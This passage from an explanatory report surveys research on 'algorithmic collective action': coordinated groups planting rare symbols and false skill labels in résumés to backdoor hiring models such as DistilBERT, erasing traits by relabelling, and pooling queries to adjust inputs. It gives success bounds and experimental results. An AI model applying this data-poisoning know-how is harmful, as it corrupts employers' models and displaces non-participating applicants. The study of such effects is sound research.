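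One such method, JTT, trains the model twice. The first run produces a weak model, and every record that this model gets wrong counts λ times as much in the second run. If the weak model is wrong on a share E of all records and a share E_c of the collective's, the collective's effective size is

α_eff = α · (λE_c + 1 − E_c) / (λE + 1 − E).

Suppose λ is 20 and the weak model gets 5% of all records wrong. A collective with 1% of the data is too small for the weak model to learn its mark, so the model might get 60% of the collective's records wrong. The collective would then count as 6.4% of the data. The weak model would probably learn the mark of a collective with 20% of the data. If it got only 2% of that collective's records wrong, the collective would count as 14% of the data.

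Ben-Dov and colleagues saw this reversal when they compared JTT and a similar method with ordinary training. They tested artificial points on a plane and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, where the mark was a change in brightness too slight for people to see. Small collectives did better under the reweighting methods than under ordinary training. This advantage disappeared once the group held about 20% of the artificial data or 10% of the photos, and larger groups did worse than under ordinary training. A campaign that keeps recruiting can lose part of its advantage against a firm that trains this way.

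Other methods change the weights throughout training, moving from one poorly served part of the data to another. With one of these, CVaR-DRO, the success of a collective holding 30% of a set of bird photos swung between almost none and almost complete from one pass over the data to the next, so the result depended on when training stopped. A firm would normally keep the version that does best on a validation set, which is made up of records held back from training. When the validation set contained no altered records, the collective's success was zero. When it did contain some, their share of the validation set mattered much more than their share of the training data. Under ordinary training, the share of the training data mattered much more, and 10% was enough for nearly full success.

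An employer that splits its records at random would put altered résumés into both the training and validation sets. An employer that validates on separate data, such as assessments of long-serving staff, might discard the versions of the model that a group had influenced without suspecting that the group existed. It isn't clear how many hiring vendors train in these ways. Pymetrics dealt with fairness by discarding models that failed a test, which gives no record extra weight.

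### Simple patterns come first

Most current models learn by some form of gradient descent, which corrects the model in many small steps. Models trained this way tend to learn simple patterns first and may ignore complicated ones. Ben-Dov and colleagues ran three experiments on how a collective could exploit this tendency.

In the first, each record was a point on a plane. A single cut along the horizontal axis was enough to predict the label, while the vertical axis predicted it only through a series of alternating blocks. The collective gave the target label to points in the lower half. Its success grew as the researchers raised the number of blocks from two to eight, because the model increasingly relied on the horizontal axis alone. The ordinary pattern along the vertical axis had become too complicated to interfere with the collective's mark, which worked almost as if nobody else were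 using that axis.

The second experiment paired a handwritten digit with a photo of a car or a truck. The photo determined the label, but in some versions the digit also predicted it. The collective replaced its photos with ones from a fixed set of 100 and labelled them all "truck". This worked best when the digit was uninformative. When the digit alone could predict the label, the model relied little on the photos and so didn't learn to associate the collective's photos with "truck".

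These two results seem to conflict, since a model that doesn't use a feature helps the collective in one case and hurts it in the other. A likely reason is that one mark was easier to learn than the other. "Below the middle" is an easy rule, even on an axis where the ordinary pattern is complicated, whereas recognising 100 particular photos is hard. The third experiment fits this explanation. The labels followed a set of horizontal strips, and the collective tied its target label to the left half of the plane, which was unrelated to the ordinary labels. With more strips, a smaller collective could succeed, because training stopped after the model had learned left from right but before it had learned the strips.

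On résumés, an obvious symbol should therefore work better than a subtle change in phrasing. This result also complicates the earlier finding that longer training helped the collective, because stopping early helps a group whose mark is easier to learn than the rest of the data and hurts a group whose mark is harder to learn. Applicants would probably not know which case applied to them, and the experiments used images and artificial data points, which differ from job applications.

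### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change a model. Let d and d′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, M a training procedure with some randomness in it, and S any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

This ε is the privacy budget, not the model error in the original bounds. If ε is 1, including a worker's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ, for exceeding that limit. If ε is 15, the factor is over 3 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

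Firms usually apply differential privacy through a modified form of gradient descent. At each step, the firm computes a gradient for every record in a batch, which gives the direction and strength of the correction to the model based on that record. The firm clips any gradient longer than a limit C to that length, adds up all the gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC, and divides by the batch size.

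Clipping and noise both weaken a collective's influence. The model initially makes a large error on a marked résumé with an unexpected label, which would normally lead to a large correction, but clipping reduces it. The noise then obscures the direction that the members' gradients share. But their clipped gradients still add up, and the noise does not grow with the number of members, so a larger group can overcome it. The privacy guarantee also weakens as the group grows, because a budget of ε for one person becomes kε for a group of k. At ε = 1, a group of 100 has a combined budget of 100, which is too large to meaningfully limit the group's effect on the model.

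Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, turned this into a bound. Suppose the group wants to move the model to a particular target, which starts at a distance D. They define success S as minus the distance that remains after training, so that 0 is perfect. After T steps, with 95% probability,

S ≥ −(1 − ηk)^T · D − (σC/b) · [(1 − (1 − ηk)^T)/k] · (√m + 2.4).

Here η is the size of each step, b the size of the smallest batch, m the number of adjustable values in the model, and k the strength of the group's pull after clipping, which grows with its share α. As training continues, the first term shrinks towards zero, while the second, which comes from the noise, approaches σC(√m + 2.4)/(bk). If the firm doubles the noise, k must also double to keep the same guarantee, which requires twice as many members, other things being equal.

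The bound assumes that the group can adjust its records at every training step and knows something about the firm's clipping. Applicants submit a résumé once and would not have that knowledge. The bound helps show what makes the task harder, but it doesn't give the number of applicants needed.

To measure the effect, Solanki and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits, the same kind of small photos as before, a bank's marketing records, and résumés from the source used in the original experiment. They looked for the critical mass, the smallest collective that could get its target label almost every time. It rose as they lowered ε, at different clipping limits. Stronger privacy also hurt the firm by making the models less accurate, as shown here for the middle of three clipping limits.

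| Data | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 5 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 86% | 61% | 57% | 49% | 44% |
| Digits | 100% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank records | 82% | 82% | 82% | 83% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues argue that a firm cannot shut out a collective this way without making its own model uncompetitive. How far this holds depends on the data. An ε of 1 ruined the photo model but lowered the bank model's performance by only two points.

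The private résumé model did worse than its 86% score suggests, because the score counts every possible skill on every résumé and most people lack most of the skills. Judging by the error rates in the original experiment, a model that assigned no skills to anyone would score roughly 82%. The private model had therefore learned little from ordinary résumés, and for the firm, its resistance to a planted mark would not make up for that.

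### Privacy or influence

Workers have good reason to want privacy as well as influence, because résumés and test results are personal and someone who joins a campaign may not want others to know. Solanki and colleagues assume that the harm to each person from lost privacy grows with e^ε − 1, which nearly quadruples between ε = 1 and ε = 2. A higher ε means less noise, so the collective needs fewer recruits, but it also raises the risk that someone will identify its members. The combined burden of recruitment and lost privacy is therefore smallest at an intermediate ε. Solanki and colleagues chose the constants arbitrarily, so their model shows only that a group might sometimes prefer more privacy to more influence.

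The model does not consider whom the members need protection from. Differential privacy limits what someone can learn about a person from the trained hiring algorithm, but the employer that trained it still holds every résumé and can search them for the dash. Solanki and colleagues suggest that people might join more readily if they believed that privacy masked their actions. Those people would give up influence for some protection against outsiders and none against the employer, who is in the best position to punish them.

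An employer could also adopt differential privacy partly to weaken organised workers, while citing data-protection law. Solanki and colleagues raised this possibility but found no specific evidence of it. The drawbacks of privacy are also likely to affect some groups more than others. Solanki and colleagues cite earlier work in which private training reduced accuracy more for Black faces than for white ones. Clipping and noise make it harder for a model to learn from any small set of unusual records, whether they come from a campaign or from a minority for whom the model already performs badly.

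An earlier draft of the paper contains a more hopeful result, from a test of an attack that tries to tell whether a given photo was in the training data. Against a model with no privacy protection, the attack scored 82 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. Once a collective had altered 1% of the data, the score fell to 50. The draft's speculative explanation is that the planted mark made the model less confident in general, and the attack relies mainly on that confidence. Oddly, the score was no lower with 28% of the data altered than with 1%, so a union would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

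### What applicants could find out

Applicants would need to know whether the system learns from their records, and how those records are labelled, before they could make any of these calculations. They usually can't tell. For pymetrics, this information became public only because the company gave researchers access. Applicants who had counted only themselves and one another would have badly misjudged their share of the data.

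Workers could pool their résumés to check how many already contained a proposed mark, and pool their outcomes to see how often people like them got interviews or jobs. Both estimates would improve if the pool included people the employer had hired. Forums where workers share their experiences could also give them some idea of what the finished system rewards, though not of how it learned to do so.

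The details of training are much harder to get. A firm might advertise that it uses differential privacy to reassure people, but the group would also need the values of ε and the clipping limit. The firm also decides internally whether to reweight its records, when to stop training and what data to validate on. Ben-Dov and colleagues suggest that a group needs to know less to do well against some reweighting methods than to exploit the preference for simple patterns. A small group benefits from those reweighting methods without doing anything special, but to exploit the preference for simple patterns it has to design its mark around the firm's data.

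Applicants could also test the plan by adding the mark, waiting for the employer to retrain, and then sending in matched pairs of applications with and without it. This requires no knowledge of the algorithm, but it could take a full hiring cycle, and the members would run the risk before they knew whether the plan worked. If the two sets of applications did equally well, the group wouldn't know why. The group might have been too small, the firm might have added too much noise, or the model might never have trained on the members' résumés.

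## When several groups act on the same system

A test like this could also fail because another group is working against the first, perhaps unknowingly. Freelancers on one platform have different trades, want different things from its model, and need not announce their campaigns. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 freelancers put a dash in their résumés and list themselves as web developers, so that the model learns to tag any résumé with a dash "web developer". Another 1,000 run the same kind of campaign for the tag "database administrator". Both campaigns can work if the second group chooses a different rare symbol, but if it also chooses the dash, the model gets contradictory examples and both can fail.

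### Two groups, one model

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for such cases. The firm trains one model on both groups' altered records and everybody else's unaltered ones, and each group judges that model by its own aim. The groups may differ in what they want, who belongs to them, which data they can change, how much they know about the model, whose results they hope to affect, and whether they can measure their success. For instance, the web developers in the example might be able to change their labels, while the database group can change only its text. The researchers measure how much one group affects the other by comparing the second group's result when it acts alone with its result when both groups act.

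In a repeat of the original résumé experiment, two groups each planted a symbol in their members' résumés and changed the labels, one to "software developer" and the other to "web developer". A group succeeded if its label was the model's top prediction.

When one group used an opening curly brace and the other a closing one, both succeeded almost every time once they were large enough. While they were small, each did better with the other present than alone. Both groups did worse together than alone when the researchers gave them two obscure symbols that never occur in the original résumés, although the symbols' rarity should have made them safer. The software that converts text into entries in DistilBERT's vocabulary had converted both symbols to the same entry, so the groups had unknowingly planted the same mark.

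Two groups that deliberately used the same symbol for different labels also lowered each other's success rates. Across the experiments, a group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could drop to about 25% when another group was active. The model makes only one top prediction per résumé, so two groups using symbols it cannot distinguish cannot have success rates that add up to more than 100%. With symbols it could distinguish, each group could have come close to 100%. When the groups used different symbols for the same label, neither lost much.

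With the two obscure symbols, the web developer group needed nearly twice as many members as the software developer group to succeed. Karan and colleagues don't explain the gap, but "software developer" is a much more common label than "web developer" in this dataset, which may have given the software developer group an advantage. When a third group joined with the same target as the web developer group, the web developer group's success rose and the software developer group's fell.

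How strongly groups interact seems to depend on the model. The researchers also trained logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, on US census records to predict who has a high income. One group tried to get craft and repair workers classed as high earners, and another tried to get executives classed as low earners. The groups barely affected each other, but the first group also had little effect on the model, raising its own success from about 10% to at most 15% even when everyone in the occupation took part.

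In a third test, groups of 10 to 50 users of a film recommender changed their ratings of ten films. Two groups helped each other when both were promoting films or both were demoting them. A promoting group and a demoting group reduced each other's effect, even when the researchers chose groups with tastes as different as possible. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were, although groups made up entirely of similar users were somewhat worse at demoting films. That difference gives freelancers a weak reason to recruit outside their own trade.

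### The bound for several groups

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the single-group bound to any number of groups. For a group c that can change both text and labels, and an error-free model, it becomes

S_c ≥ 1 − ((1 − ᾱ)/α_c) · Δ_c ξ_c − ((ᾱ − α_c − β_c)/α_c) · ξ.

Here α_c is the group's share of the population and ᾱ is the share of all the groups together. As before, ξ_c is how common the group's mark is among ordinary résumés, and Δ_c is how far its target label trails there. In the new last term, β_c is the combined share of other groups with the same target, so ᾱ − α_c − β_c is the combined share of groups with a different target. The overlap, ξ, is the largest share of any other group's altered résumés that also carry this group's mark. Ordinary résumés that already have the mark reduce a group's success,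 and so do rival groups, in proportion to their size and how often they use the same mark.

In the example, both groups have 1% of the platform. As in the single-group example, one ordinary résumé in a thousand has a dash by chance, always with some other label. If the database group uses a different symbol, its members have the dash only as often as anyone else, so ξ is 0.001. The web developers' guarantee is then

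1 − (0.98/0.01) · 0.001 − (0.01/0.01) · 0.001 = 90.1%,

which is what it would be if the second group did not exist. The groups are independent.

If both groups use the dash, every résumé in the database group carries the web developers' mark, so ξ is 1 and the last term alone subtracts 100 points. Neither group then has any guarantee. Partial overlap reduces the guarantee less. If one in ten of the database group's résumés had a dash, the web developers' guarantee would be about 80%.

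The formula overestimates how many members the web developers would need to recover a 90% guarantee. It gives about 10,900, compared with about 1,000 if they had no rival. If both groups are fair samples of the platform, their members are spread across the kinds of résumé in the same proportions, so a web developer group twice the size of its rival would outnumber it in almost every kind.

Model error increases both losses. In this example, an ε of 0.1 multiplies each by 1.5 and lowers the guarantee for separate marks from 90% to 85%. Rivals do more harm to groups that can change only their text, because the overlap term is also divided by p, the smallest chance that any kind of résumé has the target label. If p is 0.1, a rival of equal size with a 1% overlap lowers the guarantee by ten points instead of one.

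*Sync or Sink* derives a similar bound for two groups, but also multiplies the overlap by how far the first group's target label trails among the second group's résumés with that mark. It uses this to explain the trouble with the obscure symbols. Two marks overlap if the model treats them as similar, even if they look different to the people who chose them. A list of marks already in use would help groups avoid collisions, but it would also show the employer which marks to delete.

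### What a group can work out for itself

The 2025 bound assumes that the group knows the whole population. In their 2026 paper, Battiloro and colleagues combined it with the method in which members pool their unaltered records to estimate their chances. For an error-free model, a group of n people can count on winning a given form of marked résumé if

α_c · (a − 2R(n)) > Σ α_d Δ_d + α_0 · (Δ_0 + 2R(n) + 2R(n_0)).

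The left side is the group's own weight, where a is the share of its altered records that take this form and R is the margin for sampling error. The sum covers every other group d. Here α_d is that group's share of the training data, and Δ_d is the lead of the strongest rival label over the target among its altered records of that form. The last part is the same comparison for the n_0 people who belong to no group and make up a share α_0 of the training data.

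When Δ_d is negative, the other group helps, and its members count towards the target. If four groups of equal size plant the same mark for the same skill, they count as one group with all their members. If they use four different marks, each group can count only its own quarter of the members. If they use the same mark for four different skills, none has a guarantee. In the running example, one group of 1,000 has a guarantee of 90% under the earlier bound, whereas four groups of 250 with separate marks have guarantees of about 60% each.

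Allying can also reduce the number of members each group needs to overcome sampling error. With ten labels and a mark that counts as a single form, a group acting alone on the example platform would need roughly 6,200 members before the 2026 formula guaranteed anything. Two allied groups would need about 3,700 each.

A group can compute a from its own records and, if its members are typical of the platform, estimate Δ_0 from them too. It cannot compute the sum over other groups. The platform or a trusted third party could publish that sum without revealing any one group's plans, though a platform has little reason to help. Without the published sum, the group can assume the worst case, in which everyone in every other group opposes it. It then gets no guarantee unless it outnumbers all of them together. It can also list the plans that others might be using, try each one on its own records,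 and average the results. The resulting estimate is too optimistic if the rival's actual plan conflicts with the group's more than the average plan on the list does.

A group that doesn't know its rival's plan can overestimate how many members it needs. In one simulated dataset of two million records, a group that knew its rival's plan needed between 31,000 and 36,000 members for a guarantee of just 10%. With only a list of possible plans, it estimated that it needed between 33,200 and 64,800, depending on the groups' combined size.

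Groups based on a trade face a further problem because their members are not typical of the platform's users. Battiloro and colleagues measure this by comparing the share of members who fit a given description with the share of all users who do, and taking the largest gap across all descriptions. For a group acting alone, their formula implies that the guarantee disappears once this gap exceeds half the group's share of the platform. A group with 10% of users would lose the guarantee if 29% of its members were web developers, compared with 23% of all users. A group made up only of web developers could never have the guarantee. Its campaign might still work, but the members could not confirm this in advance from their own records.

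### How even contests end

Battiloro and colleagues tested the theory on trained models by having two groups alter a total of 30% of 877,909 US census records. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each group's mark was a fixed combination of ordinary features, such as occupation, education and hours worked, rather than a symbol. The first group set nine of the ten features and left only sex unchanged. In the partly overlapping case, the second group also left marital status unchanged. The table gives each group's success, with the first group listed first, for gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model.

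| Split of members | Same mark, same label | Same mark, different labels | Partly overlapping marks, different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| 35 / 65 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 48% / 76% |
| 50 / 50 | 100% / 100% | 52% / 48% | 100% / 46% |
| 65 / 35 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 46% |
| 80 / 20 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 46% |

When two groups used the same mark with different labels, only the larger one succeeded. A smaller group with 35% of the members did no better than one with 20%. So for the two groups of freelancers, a lead of a few hundred members could decide which skill the algorithm links to the dash.

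With the even split, the model gave one label to marked men and the other to marked women. The 52% success rate implies this because sex was the only feature that could still vary between marked records. Neither group had intended this, but two campaigns that cancel out overall can still leave a model that treats people differently by sex.

The weaker group did better when the overlap was only partial. When the second group was smaller, it still succeeded with the 46% of people whose marital status kept them outside the first group's combination. The tree model met the guaranteed minimum in every test on both the census data and an artificial dataset. Logistic regression fell short in two of 30 tests on the artificial data, where the groups' overlapping marks formed a pattern too complicated for it to represent.

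### Members who get it wrong

Members of a group can also interfere with each other. *Sync or Sink* treats members who misunderstand the plan as a second group with a slightly different plan. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 web developers in the example add the dash but forget to change their labels. In the worst case, their résumés are evidence for other labels, and the guarantee falls from 90% to about 63%. If those 200 had stayed out of the campaign, the guarantee would have been about 88%.

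The experiments used 20,000 training résumés, with a curly brace after every 20 words as the mark and "software developer" as the target. Some members used the wrong symbol, random placement, or both. In a group of 100 (0.5% of the data), errors in the text alone had little effect on success. When the same members also gave themselves random labels, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% at the highest error rates.

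A smaller group could do better than a larger one if its members made fewer mistakes. A campaign with 50 members, 10% of whom got both the text and the label wrong, succeeded more often than one with 100 members and a 40% error rate. The larger group had more members who followed the plan correctly (60 compared with 45), so the 40 who made mistakes must have actively harmed the campaign.

Using the wrong symbol did more harm than putting the right one in the wrong place, and many different wrong symbols did more harm than a few. An organiser would do well to focus more on giving members text to copy than on explaining where it goes. *Sync or Sink* compares this with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that small, similar groups are better at managing shared resources. It also notes that some errors could come from infiltrators. A rival group or an employer could join a campaign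 and mislabel a few dozen résumés to spoil it.

### When a member's gain is someone else's loss

A mark that works also takes jobs from other freelancers, since clients have a limited number to give. The dash moves project managers ahead of web developers who didn't agree to the campaign and might have done the work better.

In response to the related charge that such campaigns are attacks, Karan and colleagues argue that calling the people who influence a model attackers, and those who protect it defenders, assumes that the model is already good for everyone. Hiring models often aren't. Some pymetrics positions, for example, had low recommendation rates for Black applicants. Non-members who lose a place after a campaign may have held it partly because the earlier model favoured them. Some campaigns also aim to help people other than their members. *Altruistic Collective Action in Recommender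 Systems* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) describes users who deliberately interact with content that a platform's algorithm suppresses.

Some evidence suggests that the harm to outsiders can be small. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who reordered their playlists to promote one song, and found no sign that particular songs or artists suffered disproportionately. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the quality of recommendations stayed largely the same for listeners outside the group. But a music service makes so many recommendations that the loss is spread thinly over many songs, whereas when a client hires one web developer, the loss falls on whoever would otherwise have got the job.

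The reply about existing bias is a good answer to the claim that any change to the model is unfair, but it doesn't justify every campaign. It is most convincing when the model had underrated the people who gain. Nothing suggests that the project managers in the example were underrated as web developers, or that the web developers they displace had been unfairly favoured. Workers who are already doing well can also use the method. Battiloro and colleagues acknowledge that it can serve harmful coordination, and in their results the larger group has the advantage, whichever group has the better complaint. A union that covered both trades could give each its own mark so that their campaigns didn't cancel each other out, but freelancers outside the union would then have to compete with two campaigns.

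## Removing the influence of a group trait

Some groups want a hiring model to stop penalising them for a trait, such as a career gap, a foreign degree or a name that suggests their ethnicity. Removing a trait's influence usually takes far more people than planting a rare mark, because the trait, unlike the mark, already has a pattern of labels that the group has to outweigh.

### The erasure strategy

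Hardt and colleagues analysed erasure alongside planting, although their experiments covered only planting. Write g(x) for the résumé x with the trait removed, for instance with a career gap filled in. The collective succeeds if the model makes the same prediction either way:

S(α) = Pr{f(x) = f(g(x))}, with x drawn from P0.

Members change only their labels, not their résumés. Each member takes the label most common among people with similar résumés but without the trait. If freelancers with the same experience and no career gap are mostly tagged "senior developer", a member with a career gap tags herself "senior developer" too. Once enough members do this, a gap no longer changes which label is most common, so the labels give the model no basis for changing its prediction because of one.

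The number of people needed depends on τ, which measures how much the trait helps predict the label once the rest of the résumé is known. For a résumé x, let τ(x) be the largest change in any label's probability when the trait is removed. Then τ is the average of τ(x) over the population.

The members who share a kind of résumé all support one label, the one that leads when the trait is removed. Putting the trait back can lower that label's probability by at most τ(x) and raise a rival's by at most τ(x). Among everyone else, the rival can therefore lead by no more than 2τ(x), and an error-free model sides with the members if

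α > 2(1 − α)τ(x).

Averaging over all résumés, as in the proof for planting, gives the bound that Hardt and colleagues published:

S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α)/α) · τ − ε/(1 − ε).

With no model error, the critical mass for a target success S* is at most τ / ((1 − S*)/2 + τ). If the trait shifts the probability of a label by two percentage points on average, τ is 0.02, and a 90% target requires at most 0.02/0.07, or about 29% of the population. On a platform with 100,000 freelancers, that is roughly 28,600 people, compared with about 1,000 in the planted-mark example. Both figures are worst-case guarantees.

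Model error may do more damage than this formula implies. *Fairness for the People, by the People* (Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which the last term is also divided by α. With ε = 0.01 and a collective of 29%, the deduction for error is about 3.5 percentage points in that version, compared with one point in the published formula.

Members also need to know which labels people without the trait usually get. They can pool their records to estimate this, and *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* gives an erasure guarantee that a group can compute from its own data. But if every member has a career gap, the pool contains no one to compare them with, so the group has to recruit some people without gaps or at least get their data.

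### A 90% target can mean nothing

S counts everyone on the platform, including people who don't have the trait. Suppose one freelancer in ten has a career gap, which shifts the probability of a label by 20 points for each of them, and τ is again 0.02. The other nine in ten have no gap to fill in, so the model's output is already the same for both versions of their résumés, and S is at least 90% before anyone acts. To remove the gap's influence for nine in ten of the people who have one, the group needs an S of 99%. By the formula, 80% of the platform would have to take part.

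In this case the formula greatly overstates the difficulty. People without a gap don't need to change anything, so only the collective's share of the people with one matters. If the gap matters equally for all of them, τ(x) is 0.2 for each, and the condition above holds once 29% of them take part, which is just under 3% of the platform. (The match with the earlier 29% is a coincidence.) The formula gives a much higher figure because it allows for cases where the gap matters enormously for some résumés and hardly at all for others.

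Even complete success might not help applicants much, because S depends only on the label to which the model gives the highest probability. If an employer hires 5% of applicants, an accurate model may predict "not hired" for almost everybody, with or without a gap, which makes S close to 100%. The employer can still rank applicants by their scores, and the gap can still push people down the list.

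### When only the minority takes part

The original strategy might require some members of the majority to give themselves a worse label. Few would volunteer for that, so Ben-Dov and colleagues limited the collective to the minority and let its members change labels only from negative to positive. The collective has to estimate what label each person would have had as a member of the majority, since nobody knows this.

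Researchers have tested three ways for a group to score its members and choose who should change their labels. The group can train a model on majority records alone and use it to estimate how likely each member is to have a positive label. It can find the majority records most similar to a member's and count how many are positive. Or it can measure how close a member is to the nearest positive majority records. The members with the highest scores then change their labels, up to a limit the group sets.

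The researchers ran this on six datasets, none of which concerned hiring. Two contained US census records with income as the label, and the others covered reoffending by criminal defendants, high-school exam results, photos of birds and toxic online comments. They trained gradient-boosted trees on the altered data and tested them on unaltered data. Their main measure of unfairness, equalised odds, averages two gaps between the groups, one in how often people who deserve a positive prediction get one and the other in how often people who don't deserve one get one anyway.

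In a small artificial example that shows the effect at its best, Ben-Dov and colleagues cut unfairness from 0.13 to 0.03 by changing six labels, while the model's error rate stayed at 0.15. On the real datasets, unfairness also fell substantially for a small increase in error. The gains levelled off once about 30% of the minority took part, according to *Minority Collective Action for User-Side Fairness*. If the minority were a tenth of the platform's users, that would be 3% of all users.

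Choosing at random which members' labels to change did worst overall, though none of the three methods was best everywhere. The group needed surprisingly little information about the majority. With the first method, ten majority records gave nearly the same trade-off between fairness and accuracy as the full set, although the group then had to change more labels. Changing too many labels made unfairness rise again, because the model began to disadvantage the majority.

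No minority group removed the unfairness completely, whereas some methods available to firms did, but with many more errors. Ben-Dov and colleagues also constructed a case in which a minority can achieve nothing. The majority is so much larger that its most extreme records alone determine where the classifier draws its boundary. Even if every member of the minority claims a positive label, the classifier labels the majority perfectly and the minority no better than chance. The proof uses a support vector machine, the type of classifier that pymetrics used. However, pymetrics also limited extreme values, which the proof does not cover.

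Mistakes in guessing the labels raise the number of people needed. If the group picks the wrong label for a share ρ of people, the bound for an error-free model becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α)/((1 − 2ρ)α)) · τ.

In the example with τ = 0.02, a mistake rate of 10% raises the critical mass from 29% to 33%, and a rate of 25% raises it to 44%. At 50%, the members' labels are no better than random and the guarantee no longer holds.

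The estimates may also be wrong if the same features don't indicate ability in both groups. Ben-Dov and colleagues give the example of a management job for which majority applicants mostly have degrees and minority applicants mostly have practical experience. Comparing a minority applicant with the majority applicants most like her then reveals little about whether she could do the job.

### Who writes the label

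For hiring, the biggest assumption is that members can change their own labels. The experiments didn't test this, since the researchers changed the labels themselves. In some of the datasets, people couldn't have changed their own labels, which recorded facts such as whether a defendant reoffended or what a student scored on an exam.

Ben-Dov and colleagues give an example from recruitment, in which a firm trains a model to recognise skills in résumés. Applicants from a disadvantaged group have less formal education, and the model misses the skills they learned at work. The applicants respond by describing shop work as sales experience and running shifts as management experience.

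This could work on a platform that takes its labels from the skills people list, as in the freelancer data. It is also easier to defend than the false skills in the planting strategy, because someone who has run shifts has management experience. But reframing a résumé changes both its text and any label the firm derives from it. Some of the benefit may come from giving the model clearer text, which would help that applicant even if the firm never retrained.

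Applicants can do none of this when the employer sets the labels. Some pymetrics models recommended Black applicants at much lower rates, and those applicants had no label to change. They would have had to get the employer to choose different employees as training examples, through bargaining or discrimination law.

Even if most workers hide a trait, a model can still learn to penalise it. Suppose 80% of applicants with career gaps leave them out, and these applicants are representative of everyone with a gap. If the employer keeps hiring the other 20% at the old rate, an error-free model learns the same penalty as before. The applicants who hid their gaps may avoid the penalty, but anyone who still shows one is no better off.

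### Correcting a finished model from outside

People who can't influence training may still be able to correct a finished model's errors in their own cases. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) studies this for image classifiers that work badly for some groups. Because many services limit how many queries each user can send, users pool their queries to learn how the system responds. They then work out small adjustments that make the correct answer more likely and share them, and each affected person adjusts her own images before submitting them.

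In a test with 100 kinds of image, the researchers compared pooling queries with 1,000 users each trying to correct their own image. With up to 100 queries each, users acting alone got 55% of the images classified correctly and used about 92,000 queries in total. A shared pool of 500 queries, which five people could supply, achieved 57% for all 1,000. Pooling levelled off at about 83%, whereas users with thousands of queries each could reach 98% alone because they could tailor the change to a single image. Pooling had less of an advantage over a more efficient way of acting alone. With 500 queries per person, it took 37 contributors to outperform that method, compared with three for the original one.

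The method works without retraining the model, since users change only what they submit. People who contributed no queries can also use the resulting adjustment. However, anyone who doesn't use the adjustment gets the same errors as before, and the group may have to start again when the firm replaces the model.

Doing the same in hiring would be hard. The method needs a system that answers many queries and gives a confidence score with each answer, while an applicant typically gets one decision and no score. It also relies on users knowing the correct answer. Someone who uploads a photo of a bird knows it is a bird, but an applicant can't be sure that "recommend" is the correct answer in her case, and every applicant has a reason to say it is.

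On a set of face photos labelled by gender, the adjustments produced the label they were designed for in nearly all cases where that label was correct, and in 65–85% of cases where it was wrong. Bhange and colleagues argue that a platform has little reason to block corrections that make its service more accurate, but they accept that this may change when people compete for something scarce. Jobs are scarce, and an employer would have no easy way to tell a corrected application from a manipulated one.

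### Low expectations that confirm themselves

All these methods treat what a model has learned about a group as a mistake to correct, but sometimes it is accurate because employers' own expectations made it so. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury explain how this can happen in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, two groups have the same ability and face the same costs of acquiring skills, but employers believe that fewer members of one group are qualified, so they demand stronger evidence from that group. Its members then gain less from acquiring skills, so fewer do, and the employers' belief becomes accurate.

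A made-up example shows why a single worker can't break the circle. A group has 1,000 workers, and a job is worth $10,000 to each of them. Training costs 200 of them $2,000, another 600 of them $5,000, and the remaining 200 of them $8,000. The employer can't observe training directly and relies on a test:

| | Clear pass | Unclear result | Clear fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained worker | 30% | 70% | 0% |
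| Untrained worker | 0% | 40% | 60% |

The employer hires everyone with a clear pass. It hires people with an unclear result only if at least half of them are likely to be trained.

Suppose the employer believes, correctly, that 20% of the group is trained. In that case, only 30% of the workers with an unclear result are trained, so the employer rejects all of them. Training raises a worker's chance of a job from zero to 30%, which is worth $3,000. The 200 workers who can train for $2,000 do so and the rest don't, which confirms the employer's belief.

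If one more worker trains, she pays $5,000 for an expected benefit of $3,000. The trained share of the group rises from 20% to 20.1%, and the employer doesn't change whom it hires. But if 164 more workers train together, the share reaches 36.4%. Just over half of those with an unclear result are now trained, and an employer that recognises this starts hiring people with unclear results.

Trained workers then always get a job, while untrained workers get one 40% of the time. Training is now worth $6,000, so everyone who can get it for $5,000 does. The share of workers who are trained rises to 80%, which is also self-confirming. No one has a reason to drop out, as they might with a planted mark, which workers can use without helping to plant it.

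This outcome is hard to reach because a group's reputation belongs to all its members, so each of the 164 would prefer others to take the risk. If the employer changes its policy a year late, they lose an average of $2,000 each, or $328,000 in total, which a union or a training fund might cover. The employer could notice the change without hiring anyone new, because clear passes would rise from 60 to about 109 and clear fails would drop from 480 to about 382.

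Real training also removes a difference between groups that relabelling would only hide. Suppose a second group faces the same test and costs, but employers trust it and 80% of its members train. An applicant with an unclear result then has an 88% chance of being trained if they belong to that group, and a 30% chance if they belong to the first. Group membership would therefore help a model that learned from accurate records predict who has trained. If members of the first group merely changed their labels, the employer would hire more untrained people and might eventually notice. If 80% of them trained, group membership would no longer reveal anything about an applicant with an unclear result.

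Coate and Loury mainly studied whether hiring quotas could break the circle. They found that quotas could, but could also backfire if employers met them by lowering the standard for one group. In the example, if an employer hired everyone from the first group, members of that group would gain nothing from training.

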